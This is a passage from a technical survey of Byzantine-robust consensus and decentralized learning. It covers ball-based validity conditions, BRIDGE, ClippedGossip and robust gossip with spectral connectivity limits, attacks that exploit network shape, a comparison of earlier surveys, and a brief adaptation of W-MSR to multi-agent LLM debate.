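In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) therefore measure closeness to the average directly. They average every group of n − f reports and find the smallest ball that contains all these averages. An algorithm's score is the distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the ball's radius. Greater disagreement among honest nodes enlarges the ball, so the measure does not penalise an algorithm for unavoidable error.

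A good score is not sufficient either. For the four reports 1, 2, 3 and −26 from the first section, the averages of three reports range from −7.67 to 2, so the centre of the ball is −2.83. This point has the best worst-case score, but if −26 is false, it is far outside the honest range, and a more extreme lie would move it further. Cambus and colleagues found that such outliers also spoiled results in their experiments, so they look for rules that score well and stay in a trusted region.

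They state that staying in the box is enough to limit the score but staying in the hull is not. These claims cannot both be true for the same reports, because the hull lies inside the box. The score can be unlimited under either condition if the Byzantine nodes send nothing, because only one group of n − f reports then remains, so the ball's radius is zero. Their lower bound is more informative. For rules confined to the box, the best possible score worsens as the dimension grows, up to a limit set by n and f.

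A ball has the advantage of not depending on the axes. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) requires the output to lie in the smallest ball around the honest vectors. This is easier to satisfy than the hull condition. Suppose three nodes report the corners of an equilateral triangle and one may be Byzantine. The hull of the honest vectors could then be any of the three sides, which have no common point, but the discs with those sides as diameters all contain the triangle's centre.

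The exact ball condition still has a limit that depends on dimension. According to the paper, n ≤ (d + 1)f − d nodes are too few when f ≥ d − 1. The limit disappears if the output may lie up to c radii from the ball's centre. A trusted server with an honest majority can then always achieve c < √2, but it must compute a ball for every group of n − f vectors. Familiar rules also satisfy this relaxed condition. For 100 nodes and f = 10, minimum-diameter averaging has c ≤ 1.22 and the geometric median has c ≤ 2.25.

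Without a server, the nodes average repeatedly, and the centre of the honest vectors can drift a little in every round. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) proves that the ball around the honest vectors shrinks enough to make up for this drift. The method starts from the balls around all groups of at least n − f received vectors. If n > 3f, any three of these groups share a node, so any three balls share a point. Milentijević and Schmid show that multiplying every radius by √1.5 ≈ 1.22 then gives all the balls a common point in any dimension. Each node moves to the centre of the smallest ball around the region that all the enlarged balls share.

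| Method | Messages | Nodes needed | Outputs stay within | Spread left after a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate by coordinate | On time | n > 3f | The honest box | 0.50 |
| Melnyk's ball midpoint | On time | n > 3f and n > (d + 1)f | The honest hull | 0.71 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | On time | n > 4f | 7 radii | 0.67 |
| Enlarged balls | On time | n > 3f | 2.45 radii | 0.87 |
| Melnyk's ball midpoint | Any delay | n > (d + 2)f | The honest hull | 0.71 |
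| Minimum-diameter averaging | Any delay | n > 7f | 11 radii | 0.80 |
| Enlarged balls | Any delay | n > 4f | 6.32 radii | 0.97 |

The last two columns give upper bounds, and the methods measure spread differently, so small differences mean little. Minimum-diameter averaging requires n > 7f here, which is stricter than the n ≥ 6f + 1 above, because this condition guarantees a fixed convergence speed. The factor 4f/(n − 2f) is close to 1 at n = 6f + 1 and below 0.8 when n > 7f.

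Enlarged balls tolerate more Byzantine nodes than minimum-diameter averaging and keep the outputs closer to the honest ball, but they usually need more rounds, and each round takes a lot of computation because there are so many groups. Another weakness for learning is that the ball condition's guarantee concerns the ball's radius, so it does not force the output toward the honest average when few nodes are Byzantine. With minimum-diameter averaging, the constant C approaches zero in that case.

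### Why agreement on a median can stall

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, prove that agreement by minimum-diameter averaging may never converge if the average of the chosen vectors is replaced with their geometric median. The replacement is an obvious one to try because the geometric median is a popular rule for servers.

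For example, suppose there are eight nodes and f = 2. Three honest nodes hold 0 and three hold 1. One Byzantine node reports 0 to only the first group, and the other reports 1 to only the second. Each honest node receives seven reports, including its own, and keeps six. Every choice of six has diameter 1, so suppose each node keeps the four reports that match its own number and two others. The median is then 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the same thing can happen in every later round. If the nodes used averages instead, the groups would move to 1/3 and 2/3, and the gap between them would shrink from 1 to 1/3. The median does not depend on how far away the minority values are, so nodes with different majorities can stay stuck at different values.

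Cambus and colleagues fix this with boxes. Each node computes the geometric median of every group of n − f received vectors and puts a box around these medians. It then moves to the midpoint of the overlap between that box and the box left after trimming each coordinate. The nodes converge, and the result is within a factor of 2√d of the best possible approximation to the honest geometric median. The factor is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters, so the guarantee is weak for large models. In tests with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, and unevenly distributed data, the method reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting. Methods based on the geometric median also withstood sign-flipped gradients better than methods based on the mean.

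## Training a model over a network without a server

The methods in the last section need several rounds of messages per training step and a link between every pair of nodes. Decentralized gradient descent is cheaper and works on sparse networks. Every node keeps its own copy of the model, and in each round it sends this copy to its neighbours, averages theirs with its own and takes one gradient step on its own data:

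xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − γ(t) ∇ℓᵢ(xᵢ(t))

The sum covers node i and its neighbours, the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, and the step size γ(t) usually shrinks over time. The averaging part is linear consensus, so a Byzantine node that repeats the same false model pulls the other nodes to that model once the gradient steps have become small.

### From one parameter to many

Su and Vaidya, and separately Sundaram and Gharesifard, started with single-parameter models. They replaced the average of the neighbours' values with a trimmed mean and did not change the gradient step. According to Yang and colleagues, the honest nodes then agree on the minimiser of some weighted average of their losses, but the designer does not control the weights.

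No method can guarantee finding the minimiser of the honest nodes' plain average loss. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2023), in *On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms*, point out that a Byzantine node can replace its loss and then follow the algorithm faithfully without being detectable. With losses of the form (x − c)²/2, finding the minimiser is the consensus problem again, where no rule could recover the honest average of 0, 4 and 8.

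The limit matters less when all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. Each honest node's loss is then an estimate of the same underlying loss, and so is any weighted average of these losses. With enough data, all such averages have nearly the same minimiser.

When a model has many parameters, minimising the loss along each coordinate separately gives the wrong answer, because the best value of one parameter usually depends on the others. ByRDiE (Byzantine-resilient decentralized coordinate descent) updates one coordinate at a time, using the current values of the rest, and trims the neighbours' values for that coordinate. Yang and colleagues report that it converges for strictly convex losses and identically distributed data. With n nodes holding s examples each, its error is of order a/√(ns), where a is between 1 and √n. If a is 1, the nodes learn as well as if they had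 pooled their data, and if a is √n, the guarantee is no better than for one node training alone. For 20 nodes with 2,000 examples each, a/√(ns) ranges from 0.005 to 0.022.

The drawback is speed. For a model with 7,840 parameters, one pass over the coordinates takes at least 7,840 rounds, each with a new gradient computation. Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, update all coordinates in parallel:

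1. Each node sends its whole model to its neighbours.
2. In each coordinate, it drops the f largest and f smallest of the values it received.
3. It averages the rest with its own value.
4. It subtracts its own gradient times the step size.

Unlike W-MSR, BRIDGE drops the f largest and f smallest values without checking whether they lie above or below the node's own value. It trims each coordinate separately, so a neighbour's model can be kept in some coordinates and dropped in others.

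Yang and Bajwa prove that the honest nodes agree and approach the best model as the amount of data grows, if the loss is strongly convex and the data come from one source. The network must also be redundant enough that, after all Byzantine nodes and any f other incoming links at each honest node are removed, some group of at least f + 1 nodes can still reach every other node. Nobody knows an efficient way to check this condition, but Yang and Bajwa found that random networks often meet it when every node has more than 2f neighbours.

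Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram drop the assumption of identical data. They study trimmed means and three related filters with a constant step size and strongly convex losses, and prove that the honest models approach a ball around the true minimiser at a geometric rate. The models end up only close to one another, whereas shrinking steps give exact agreement but more slowly.

### Screening models instead of gradients

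A server compares gradients that all honest nodes computed at the same model. Without a server, each node computes its gradient at its own model, and exchanging gradients alone would not bring the models into agreement. In BRIDGE and similar methods, each node therefore screens the models it receives from its neighbors and uses its own gradient unscreened.

This limits the damage a false model can do, because the honest models stay close together and a false one must be near them to avoid being discarded. But discarding an honest model loses more than discarding a gradient, since the model contains what its sender has learned from nodes further away.

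He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use a "dumbbell" network of two fully linked groups joined by a single link to show how serious this loss can be. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, and no node was Byzantine. Each node on the joining link received one model from the other group and many from its own, so the screening rules treated the outside model as an outlier. The trimmed mean, the geometric median and a rule that keeps only the models that do well on a node's own data all reached only 50% accuracy.

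The nodes split into two groups even with identical data. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and the geometric median gave each group a model with over 80% accuracy, but the average of all the nodes' models scored below 30% because the two groups had settled on different solutions.

### Clipping what neighbours send

ClippedGossip, the alternative by He and colleagues, shortens unusual messages instead of dropping them:

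xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

This is centered clipping with each node's own model as the reference. When a received model differs from the node's own by more than τᵢ, clip shortens the difference to length τᵢ. A message over the link joining the two halves of the dumbbell still affects the node that receives it, but clipping limits the effect.

The guarantee depends on b, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest node, and q, the spectral gap of the honest part of the network. He and colleagues use b because the overall share of Byzantine nodes matters little in a sparse network, where one Byzantine node linked to everyone can do far more harm than many with a few weak links. Each round of plain averaging among the honest nodes multiplies their distance from the average by at most 1 − q, where q is 1 for a complete network and 0 for a disconnected one.

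With a suitable τ, one round of ClippedGossip multiplies the distance by at most 1 − q + c√b for some constant c, so the nodes may never get closer if q is below c√b. For training with worker momentum, He and colleagues prove that the squared gradient falls to an error floor of order bG²/q², where G measures the heterogeneity of the honest data.

A rough calculation explains this floor. Gradient steps of size γ push the honest models apart by about γG per round, and averaging removes a share q of the gap, so the gap settles near γG/q. False messages can then shift the honest average by about √b times that gap. Progress stops when this shift is as large as the honest step, γ‖∇ℓ‖, which gives ‖∇ℓ‖² ≈ bG²/q². In a complete network, the floor is of the same order as with a server.

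The proven τ depends on which neighbours are honest, which a node does not know. He and colleagues instead set τ in their experiments from the distances to a node's closest neighbours, and found that small changes in τ made little difference. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), however, calls the threshold a very sensitive parameter whose effect is unclear if it is set too high.

### Robust gossip

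Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, close this gap with a general recipe. Each node screens the differences between its own model and its neighbours' models:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η F(wᵢⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ)

The rule F takes the weights and differences for all of node i's neighbours, and η is a communication step size. If F is the plain weighted sum, the update is ordinary averaging with neighbours, often called gossip. The difference between two honest nodes then appears once with each sign and cancels, so the honest average doesn't change. A robust rule changes that average only through its errors.

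The rule must be a (b, ρ)-robust summation. For any vectors zᵢ with weights wᵢ, and any set S that leaves out a total weight of at most b, it must satisfy

‖F − Σ wᵢzᵢ‖² ≤ ρb Σ wᵢ‖zᵢ‖²

where both sums cover S. If S is the set of honest neighbours, F must come close to the sum of the honest differences. The definition resembles (f, κ)-robustness, but it measures the size of the vectors from zero instead of from their average. Zero is the natural reference because a difference of zero means that the neighbour agrees with the node.

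Two practical rules meet the definition. When every link has weight 1, so that b is simply a number of neighbours, they work as follows:

- Clipping: the node shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that length, then adds them all up. This gives ρ = 2.
- Discarding: the node drops the b longest differences and adds up the rest. This gives ρ = 4.

Suppose six nodes are fully connected. Five are honest and hold 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the sixth sends 100 to everyone, and η = 1/5. With plain gossip, the honest nodes move to values between 22.4 and 24. With clipping and b = 1, the node holding 0 has differences of −2, −4, −6, −8 and −100. It shortens −100 to −8, gets a sum of −28 and moves to 5.6. The other four move to 5.2, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6. The spread of the honest values falls from 8 to 0.8, while their average drifts from 4 to 5.28. Discarding the largest difference takes all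 five honest nodes to exactly 4, which is better than clipping against this crude attack, but discarding has a worse worst case.

### Variance and bias

The main theorem describes both effects seen in the example. It uses the Laplacian matrix of the honest part of the network, which has each node's total link weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Its second smallest eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity μ₂, and μ_max is its largest eigenvalue. If V is the variance of the honest models and η is at most 1/μ_max, then after one round

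- the average squared distance of the honest models from their old average is at most [1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb)]V;
- the squared shift of the honest average is at most 2ρbηV.

In the example, μ₂ is 5 and V is 8, so both bounds are 6.4. The actual values are 1.73 and 1.64.

The condition for progress, 2ρb < μ₂, comes from comparing two quantities. Let E be the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the honest links.

1. Plain gossip reduces the total squared distance from the average by at least ηE.
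2. Each node's screening error is at most ρb times its own share of the differences. Every link counts at both ends, so the squared errors add up to at most 2ρbE.
3. These errors undo at most η/μ₂ times their sum, which is (2ρb/μ₂)ηE.
4. Progress remains if 2ρb/μ₂ is below 1.

With repeated rounds, the variance goes to zero but the shifts accumulate. Gaucher and colleagues bound the total squared shift by 4u/(q(1 − u)²) times the starting variance, where u = 2ρb/μ₂ and q = μ₂/μ_max. In a poorly connected network, this bound can exceed the starting variance, so running many rounds may leave the nodes in close agreement but further from the honest average than when they started.

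In training, nodes can exchange models once or several times per gradient step, and more exchanges can lower the error floor. Suppose the honest nodes form two groups of 50, and each node is linked to every other node in its group and to five in the other group, so that μ₂ is 10 and q is about 1/6. With clipping and b = 1, u is 0.4. Ignoring constants, the error floor is of order G²/(q²(1 − u)²), or 100G², with one exchange per step, and of order uG²/(q(1 − u)), or 4G², with about ten.

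### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee progress on every network with μ₂ ≤ 2b. Their counterexample has three groups of m nodes, with each node linked to every other node in its own group and to k nodes in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, so b = k, and the two honest groups form a network with μ₂ = 2k.

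If the two honest groups hold different values, the Byzantine nodes can send each group's own value back to it. As in the Byzantine generals problem with three generals, neither honest group can tell which of the other two groups is lying, so neither can safely change its value.

Larger groups do not prevent this failure. With m = 1,000 and k = 10, each honest node has 1,009 honest neighbours and only 10 Byzantine ones, and the network still fails. He and colleagues give a starker example, in which one link joins two honest groups, each fully linked internally, and one Byzantine node is linked to both. The first group holds 0. In one case, the second group also holds 0 and the Byzantine node pretends to lead to a group holding 1. In the other, the second group holds 1 and the Byzantine node pretends to lead to a group holding 0. The honest average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second,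 but the first group sees the same thing in both.

In a complete network with unit weights, μ₂ equals the number of honest nodes h, and b equals f. The limit 2b < μ₂ becomes 2f < n − f, so fewer than one third of the nodes may be Byzantine, as in the Byzantine generals problem. The clipping rule requires 4b < μ₂, so fewer than one fifth may be Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues show that choosing the clipping threshold with knowledge of the honest nodes would raise this limit to one third, but they leave open whether a practical rule can achieve the same limit.

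The table compares the guarantees on a complete network of 100 nodes and on the network of two 50-node honest groups.

| Method | Condition | Most Byzantine nodes, complete network | Most Byzantine neighbours, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | 2b < μ₂ | 33 | 4 |
| Robust gossip, clipping | 4b < μ₂ | 19 | 2 |
| Robust gossip, discarding | 8b < μ₂ | 11 | 1 |
| Wu and co-authors | 8b√h ≤ μ₂ | 1 | 0 |
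| ClippedGossip | cb ≤ qμ₂ | h/c | 0 if c > 1.7 |

Wu and co-authors' rule iteratively removes outliers, but its guarantee weakens as the network grows. In a complete network of 10,000 nodes, the guarantee covers 12 Byzantine nodes, while the one for robust gossip with clipping covers 1,999. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the constant c in the ClippedGossip condition is large. The factor q also makes that condition much stricter on large sparse networks. These are sufficient conditions, so the older methods may still work when the conditions are not met.

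Setting η to 1/μ_max requires knowledge of the whole network. Nodes can avoid this by telling each other how many neighbours they have and giving each link the weight 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of the neighbour counts of the two nodes it connects. Then η = 1/2 always works. If messages can be late, a node can proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, but the guarantee then holds with ρ replaced by at most 2ρ.

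### Algebraic connectivity and r-robust graphs

W-MSR depends on r-robustness, and Gaucher and colleagues suggest looking for a link between that property and μ₂. Older results establish part of this link. The isoperimetric constant of a network is the smallest ratio of links leaving a group to nodes in it, over all groups of at most half the nodes. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (2015) uses the fact that a network is r-robust if this constant is greater than r − 1. Of any two disjoint groups, one has at most half the nodes. Its members have more than r − 1 outside links on average, so at least one member has at least r.

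The constant is also at least μ₂/2. If all links have weight 1 and μ₂ > 2f, the honest part of the network is (f + 1)-robust, which is exactly what W-MSR needs when each honest node has at most f Byzantine neighbours. W-MSR can therefore reach agreement on any network below the spectral limit.

A network can be robust enough for W-MSR without meeting the spectral condition. For example, a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to the five nearest on either side, is at least 3-robust, so W-MSR tolerates one Byzantine neighbour per node. But its μ₂ is about 0.002, which is too small for the spectral condition to guarantee tolerance of even one. The guarantees also differ in that W-MSR brings the honest nodes to a common value within their range, whereas robust gossip brings them closer to their average.

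Computing μ₂ is easy, while testing r-robustness is coNP-complete. The designer does not know which nodes are honest but can test the whole network, because removing a node lowers μ₂ by at most 1. If the whole network has μ₂ > 3f, W-MSR reaches agreement wherever the f Byzantine nodes are, and μ₂ > 5f is enough for robust gossip with clipping. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) uses a bound of this kind to decide how well connected a formation of drones must stay as it moves. The test can reject networks that would work, as the ring shows, and Pirani and colleagues also call the spectral bound loose.

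### Attacks and tests

Yang and colleagues tested ByRDiE, BRIDGE and versions of BRIDGE with other screening rules on the MNIST digits. They linked each pair of 20 nodes with probability one half, ensuring that every node had at least nine neighbours, as Bulyan requires for f = 2. Each node held 2,000 images and trained a one-layer model. Without Byzantine nodes, every method except ByRDiE and the Krum version did almost as well as plain decentralized gradient descent when compared by numbers sent rather than by rounds. With two Byzantine nodes, the plain method failed, while the screening methods performed almost as well as before, with Krum the least effective of them.

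The attack was mild because the two Byzantine nodes broadcast random values between −1 and 0, although they could have sent different values to different neighbours. Yang and colleagues also ran BRIDGE on CIFAR-10 with four Byzantine nodes out of 20 and found it competitive with the server-based rules. It learned faster, which they attribute partly to the dense network, where 70% of the possible links existed.

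Later attacks exploit the shape of the network. In the dissensus attack of He and colleagues, a Byzantine node pushes each honest neighbour away from that neighbour's own honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues call this short-sighted because it maximises disagreement only in the next round. Gossip is slowest to remove disagreement that follows the eigenvector for μ₂, which is positive on one side of the network's weakest cut and negative on the other. Gaucher and colleagues' "spectral heterogeneity" attack pushes the honest nodes along this eigenvector, so the two sides drift apart. Each Byzantine node tailors its false messages to each neighbour and searches for the perturbation size that does the most damage to the aggregation rule in use.

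Gaucher and colleagues ran tests on MNIST with two fully connected groups of 13 honest nodes, where each node had eight links to the other group. Since μ₂ is 16, no method has a guarantee once each honest node has eight Byzantine neighbours. The nodes trained for 300 rounds with momentum, and the number of Byzantine neighbours varied from 1 to 11. The network-splitting attack harmed ClippedGossip, the discarding rule and the rule of Wu and co-authors more than dissensus or the small-shift attack of *A Little Is Enough* did. Robust gossip with clipping performed well under attack. The researchers conclude that the methods failed in the order their theory predicts.

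The evidence is limited because each training experiment used a single random seed and the honest networks had at most 26 nodes. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest nodes, the two network-based attacks sometimes affected the training loss without lowering test accuracy. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack makes discarding rules look perfect, because the rules remove the false messages and training then proceeds as if there were no attacker.

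He and colleagues ran their own tests on smaller networks of nine or ten honest nodes and two Byzantine ones, with four attacks. ClippedGossip did best in every test, and the geometric median, which had failed on the dumbbell network, came second.

### Networks that change

Connectivity was the main limit in these experiments, and a designer can often improve it with little effort. He et al. recommend adding random links. On the dumbbell network, one extra link between the two groups nearly doubled the spectral gap, from 0.015 to 0.029, and ClippedGossip learned faster. The other rules stayed at 50% accuracy until the nodes also averaged small groups of models before screening them.

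Changing the links in every round helps further, since no weak cut lasts. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) identifies the need for a highly connected network as a weakness of existing sparse methods. It cites "epidemic learning", in which nodes exchange models with random partners, as a way to send fewer messages.

When nodes choose partners at random, a node can by chance draw mostly Byzantine ones, just as a server can when it samples nodes. Suppose 1,000 nodes, 100 of them Byzantine, each draw 15 partners per round. A given honest node draws a Byzantine majority only about three times in 100,000 rounds, but this happens to one of the 900 honest nodes about every 40 rounds. The guarantees for fixed networks assume a limit on the Byzantine weight around every honest node, so they do not cover such a round.

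*GRANITE* (Belal, 2025) studies gossip learning on changing networks. It filters out poisoned models with a rule that adapts during training. In experiments, training converged with up to 30% Byzantine nodes, on networks up to nine times sparser than current theory requires. The theory therefore probably demands more connections than changing networks need, but tests against particular attacks cannot show how many more.

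*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of weak cuts by computing one median for the whole network. It divides the nodes into a tree of small random committees and finds the median of each coordinate by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In each step, the nodes report whether their value is at most the midpoint, and the committees add up the answers in encrypted form, with some noise for privacy. The total shows which half holds the median. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes 11 steps. A Byzantine node can change each count by at most one, as in a vote among sensors. The method tolerates just under a quarter Byzantine nodes, and Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants. It needs messages that arrive on time and secure channels between cooperating nodes, so it suits phones on the internet better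 than robots with short-range radios.

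## How surveys organise the field

The methods described so far come from signal processing, control, distributed computing and machine learning, and most surveys cover only one or two of these areas. The surveys also divide the subject in different ways, and a method that is central to one may be missing from another.

### Sensor networks

The earliest survey, *Distributed inference with Byzantine data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013), reviews data falsification in sensor networks. According to Yang and colleagues, it covers many detection methods and works out their blinding fractions. It appeared four years before Krum and so predates the screening rules for gradients.

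Two overviews of the Internet of Things followed in 2018. *Approaches to secure inference in the Internet of Things*, by Zhang, Blum and Poor, covers performance bounds, algorithms and effective attacks on sensor networks. The other, by Chen and colleagues, divides defences into preventive ones, such as authentication, which keep attackers out, and reactive ones, which keep the system working after attackers get in. It splits the reactive defences into the explicit and implicit kinds described under detection.

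This division suits tasks where identifying the compromised device is useful in itself. For example, a power company can replace a meter once it knows the meter has been hacked. The division is less helpful for training, where most screening rules are implicit. Chen and colleagues mention optimization only in a short list of other work.

### One frame for four tasks

The survey by Yang and colleagues, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, covers all four tasks. It divides the subject first by network layout and then by task. The server-based half covers detection, estimation and learning. The peer-to-peer half starts with consensus, because the other tasks use it, and then covers those three tasks.

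They treat screening as the shared idea in training and consensus, but not in every cell of the grid. The grid therefore shows which problems are related, but does not imply that they all have the same solution.

### Surveys since 2020

Liu (2021) treats every problem as minimising a sum of cost functions. He first asks when a solution exists, which leads to 2f-redundancy, and then reviews the algorithms. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he includes gradient coding, in which the server gives the same data to several nodes and compares their replies. One such method, Draco, sends each piece of data to r nodes and recovers the exact gradient despite up to (r − 1)/2 Byzantine nodes. With r = 3, it tolerates one Byzantine node but triples the nodes' computation. Another method reduces computation by checking only in randomly chosen rounds. Both require a server that can distribute the data.

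Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, sort more than 40 training methods into filtering (their name for screening), coding and blockchain. In one of the blockchain methods, members of a coalition take turns updating a shared model, and the others must approve each update before it joins a permanent record. Bouhata and colleagues also classify the methods by whether the server waits for every node, which it does in 84% of them.

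Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot also focus on machine learning in *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer* and their 2024 book, *Robust Machine Learning*. The Primer compares methods by breakdown point, robustness and the number of gradients the nodes must compute.

Pirani and colleagues (2022) organise networked control around measures of connectivity. They describe consensus and distributed inference as special cases of the algorithms they cover.

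*A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject by whether the attacker wants to steal private data or damage the model. It covers encryption and differential privacy as well as screening. Khan and colleagues' 2025 review of defences and the *SoK* comparison from the same year are narrower, covering attacks and defences in federated learning.

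| Survey | Year | Tasks | Layouts | Organising idea | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty, Tong and Varshney | 2013 | Detection, estimation | Mainly server-based | Data falsification and blinding | Learning |
| Chen and colleagues | 2018 | Detection, estimation, consensus | Both | Explicit or implicit defence | Learning |
| Zhang, Blum and Poor | 2018 | Inference from sensors | Sensor networks | Bounds, algorithms, attacks | Learning |
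| Yang and colleagues | 2020 | All four | Both | Layout, then task | Coding, blockchain, privacy |
| Liu | 2021 | Optimization, learning | Both, mainly server-based | Redundancy, then algorithms | Detection |
| Bouhata and colleagues | 2022 | Learning | Both | Filtering, coding or blockchain | Detection, sensor estimation |
| Pirani and colleagues | 2022 | Consensus, inference, control | Peer-to-peer | Network connectivity | Server-based training |
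| Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot | 2023–24 | Learning | Mainly server-based | Breakdown point, robustness, gradient cost | Detection, sensor estimation |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | Optimization, learning, consensus | Both | Privacy attacks or model attacks | Detection |

### Clashing terms

A reader who moves between these surveys has to translate even the names of the two layouts.

| Survey | With a server | Without a server |
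|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2018) | "Centralized" if it receives raw data, "decentralized" if nodes process the data first | "Fully distributed" |
| Yang and colleagues | "Distributed" | "Decentralized" |
| Liu (2021) | "Server-based" or "centralized" | "Peer-to-peer" or "decentralized" |
| Bouhata and colleagues | "Centralized" | "Decentralized", which also covers several servers |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | "Federated" | "Distributed" |

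In the last survey, "decentralized" covers both layouts. The word can therefore mean with a server, without one, or either.

Papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. Yang and colleagues write M for the number of nodes, b for the number of Byzantine nodes and N for the number of examples each node holds. In Chen and colleagues' overview, N is the number of devices, and in work on robust gossip, b is the weight of Byzantine neighbours.

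Some terms have conflicting definitions that can mislead even a careful reader. In Liu's survey, a method is (f, ε)-resilient if its output lies within ε of a true minimiser, whereas Allouah and colleagues use the same name for a bound of ε on the squared gradient. For the loss 0.005x², the point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the minimiser, and its squared gradient is 0.0001. This output therefore meets Liu's definition only if ε is at least 1, but meets Allouah and colleagues' definition with ε = 0.0001.

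### Is it one field?

The first argument for treating these topics as one field is that they share rules. Dolev and colleagues trimmed extreme values in 1986 for use with clocks and sensors, and W-MSR, observers for control systems and BRIDGE use the same operation. Li and colleagues cite a result that most leading aggregation rules for training satisfy a single definition, which bounds the error in terms of the largest deviation among honest messages.

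The theorems are stronger evidence, because some convert one problem into another. Liu describes Byzantine optimization as a special case of Byzantine consensus. Averaging agreement and learning are equivalent, so each problem can be converted into the other. In estimation, 2f-sparse observability is a special case of 2f-redundancy.

The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues shows why an attacker has the same target with a server as in a peer-to-peer network. In this formulation, every node keeps its own copy of the model, and all copies must be equal. After each node takes a gradient step, the method replaces the copies with the nearest set of equal ones, in which each copy is the average of the originals. Copies of 1, 2 and 6, for example, all become 3. A server computes this average directly, and a peer-to-peer network approaches it by averaging with neighbours. In either layout, an attacker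 tries to corrupt the average, so the defence is a robust aggregation rule at the server or a robust consensus method in the peer-to-peer network.

The tasks have different goals. Consensus may settle on any value within the range of the honest nodes' values, but a detector that uses such a value can give the wrong answer, and a learner needs something close to the honest nodes' average.

Assumptions about attackers also differ. Yang and colleagues note that work on inference with a server mostly assumes Byzantine nodes that do not collude, whereas the analysis of screening rules allows them to know every honest message. Results that depend on the weaker attacker, such as blinding fractions above one half when sensors send longer messages, do not carry over to training.

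The research communities have also overlooked each other's work. Bouhata and colleagues report finding only one earlier overview, by Yang and colleagues, although Liu's survey of optimization and machine learning had appeared the year before. One missed citation is weak evidence, however, and some recent work draws on several traditions. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on the Byzantine generals, approximate agreement, robust statistics and debate between language models.

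On balance, consensus, learning and much of estimation belong together, because theorems connect them and progress on one can transfer to another. Detection is less closely related. It shares the argument from indistinguishable cases, and voting on gradient signs in learning poses the same basic problem as detection, but most defences in detection depend on a statistical model of how sensors err.

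### The open problems of 2020

Yang and colleagues ended with a list of open problems, and later work has answered some of them.

| Problem in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defences against colluding nodes in detection and estimation | Partly open: redundancy handles collusion in estimation, but many detection defences assume independent attackers |
| Estimation with nonlinear sensors | Partly solved: exhaustive search works under 2f-redundancy, but the guarantees for fast methods need convex costs or linear dynamics |
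| Unknown convergence rates for training with rules such as Krum | Largely solved for rules with a finite robustness coefficient, including Krum and MultiKrum |
| Training methods beyond plain stochastic gradient descent | Progress with momentum, variance reduction and Muon |
| Peer-to-peer learning with rules other than the trimmed mean and median | Largely solved by clipping and robust gossip |
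| How network shape affects screening | Partly solved: no method can guarantee progress on every network with μ₂ ≤ 2b, but practical rules need more |
| Faster than sublinear convergence without a server | Partly solved: geometric convergence, but only to a region around the minimiser |
| The price of robustness when no node is Byzantine | Known for a server, less clear for sparse networks |

Variance reduction is the main addition to the methods described earlier. In one form, a node occasionally computes its full gradient and in other rounds only estimates the change since the last one. Like momentum, this reduces the noise in honest messages. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) credits Wu and co-authors (2020) with first using variance reduction against Byzantine nodes. It describes the guarantees of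 Byz-VR-MARINA, a 2023 method, as the best in the literature. These are first-order methods, which use only gradients. The 2020 list also included a question about second-order methods such as Newton's.

Nobody has yet found the attack that does the most damage to all methods, which Yang and colleagues also considered an open problem.

### Language-model agents

The 2020 survey did not anticipate groups of language models that discuss a question and settle on an answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt W-MSR to such groups. The agents form a peer-to-peer network and answer a question that has one correct answer. In each round, every agent does the following:

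1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score each answer it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. It prompts its model again with the remaining answers and their scores, and takes the result as its new answer.

Here F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours any agent may have. Text, like vectors, has no natural order, so the method ranks answers by score. Unlike W-MSR, it drops answers only from the bottom, since a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer. The combining step produces a new piece of text, so no theorem guarantees that the output stays within the range of the honest answers.

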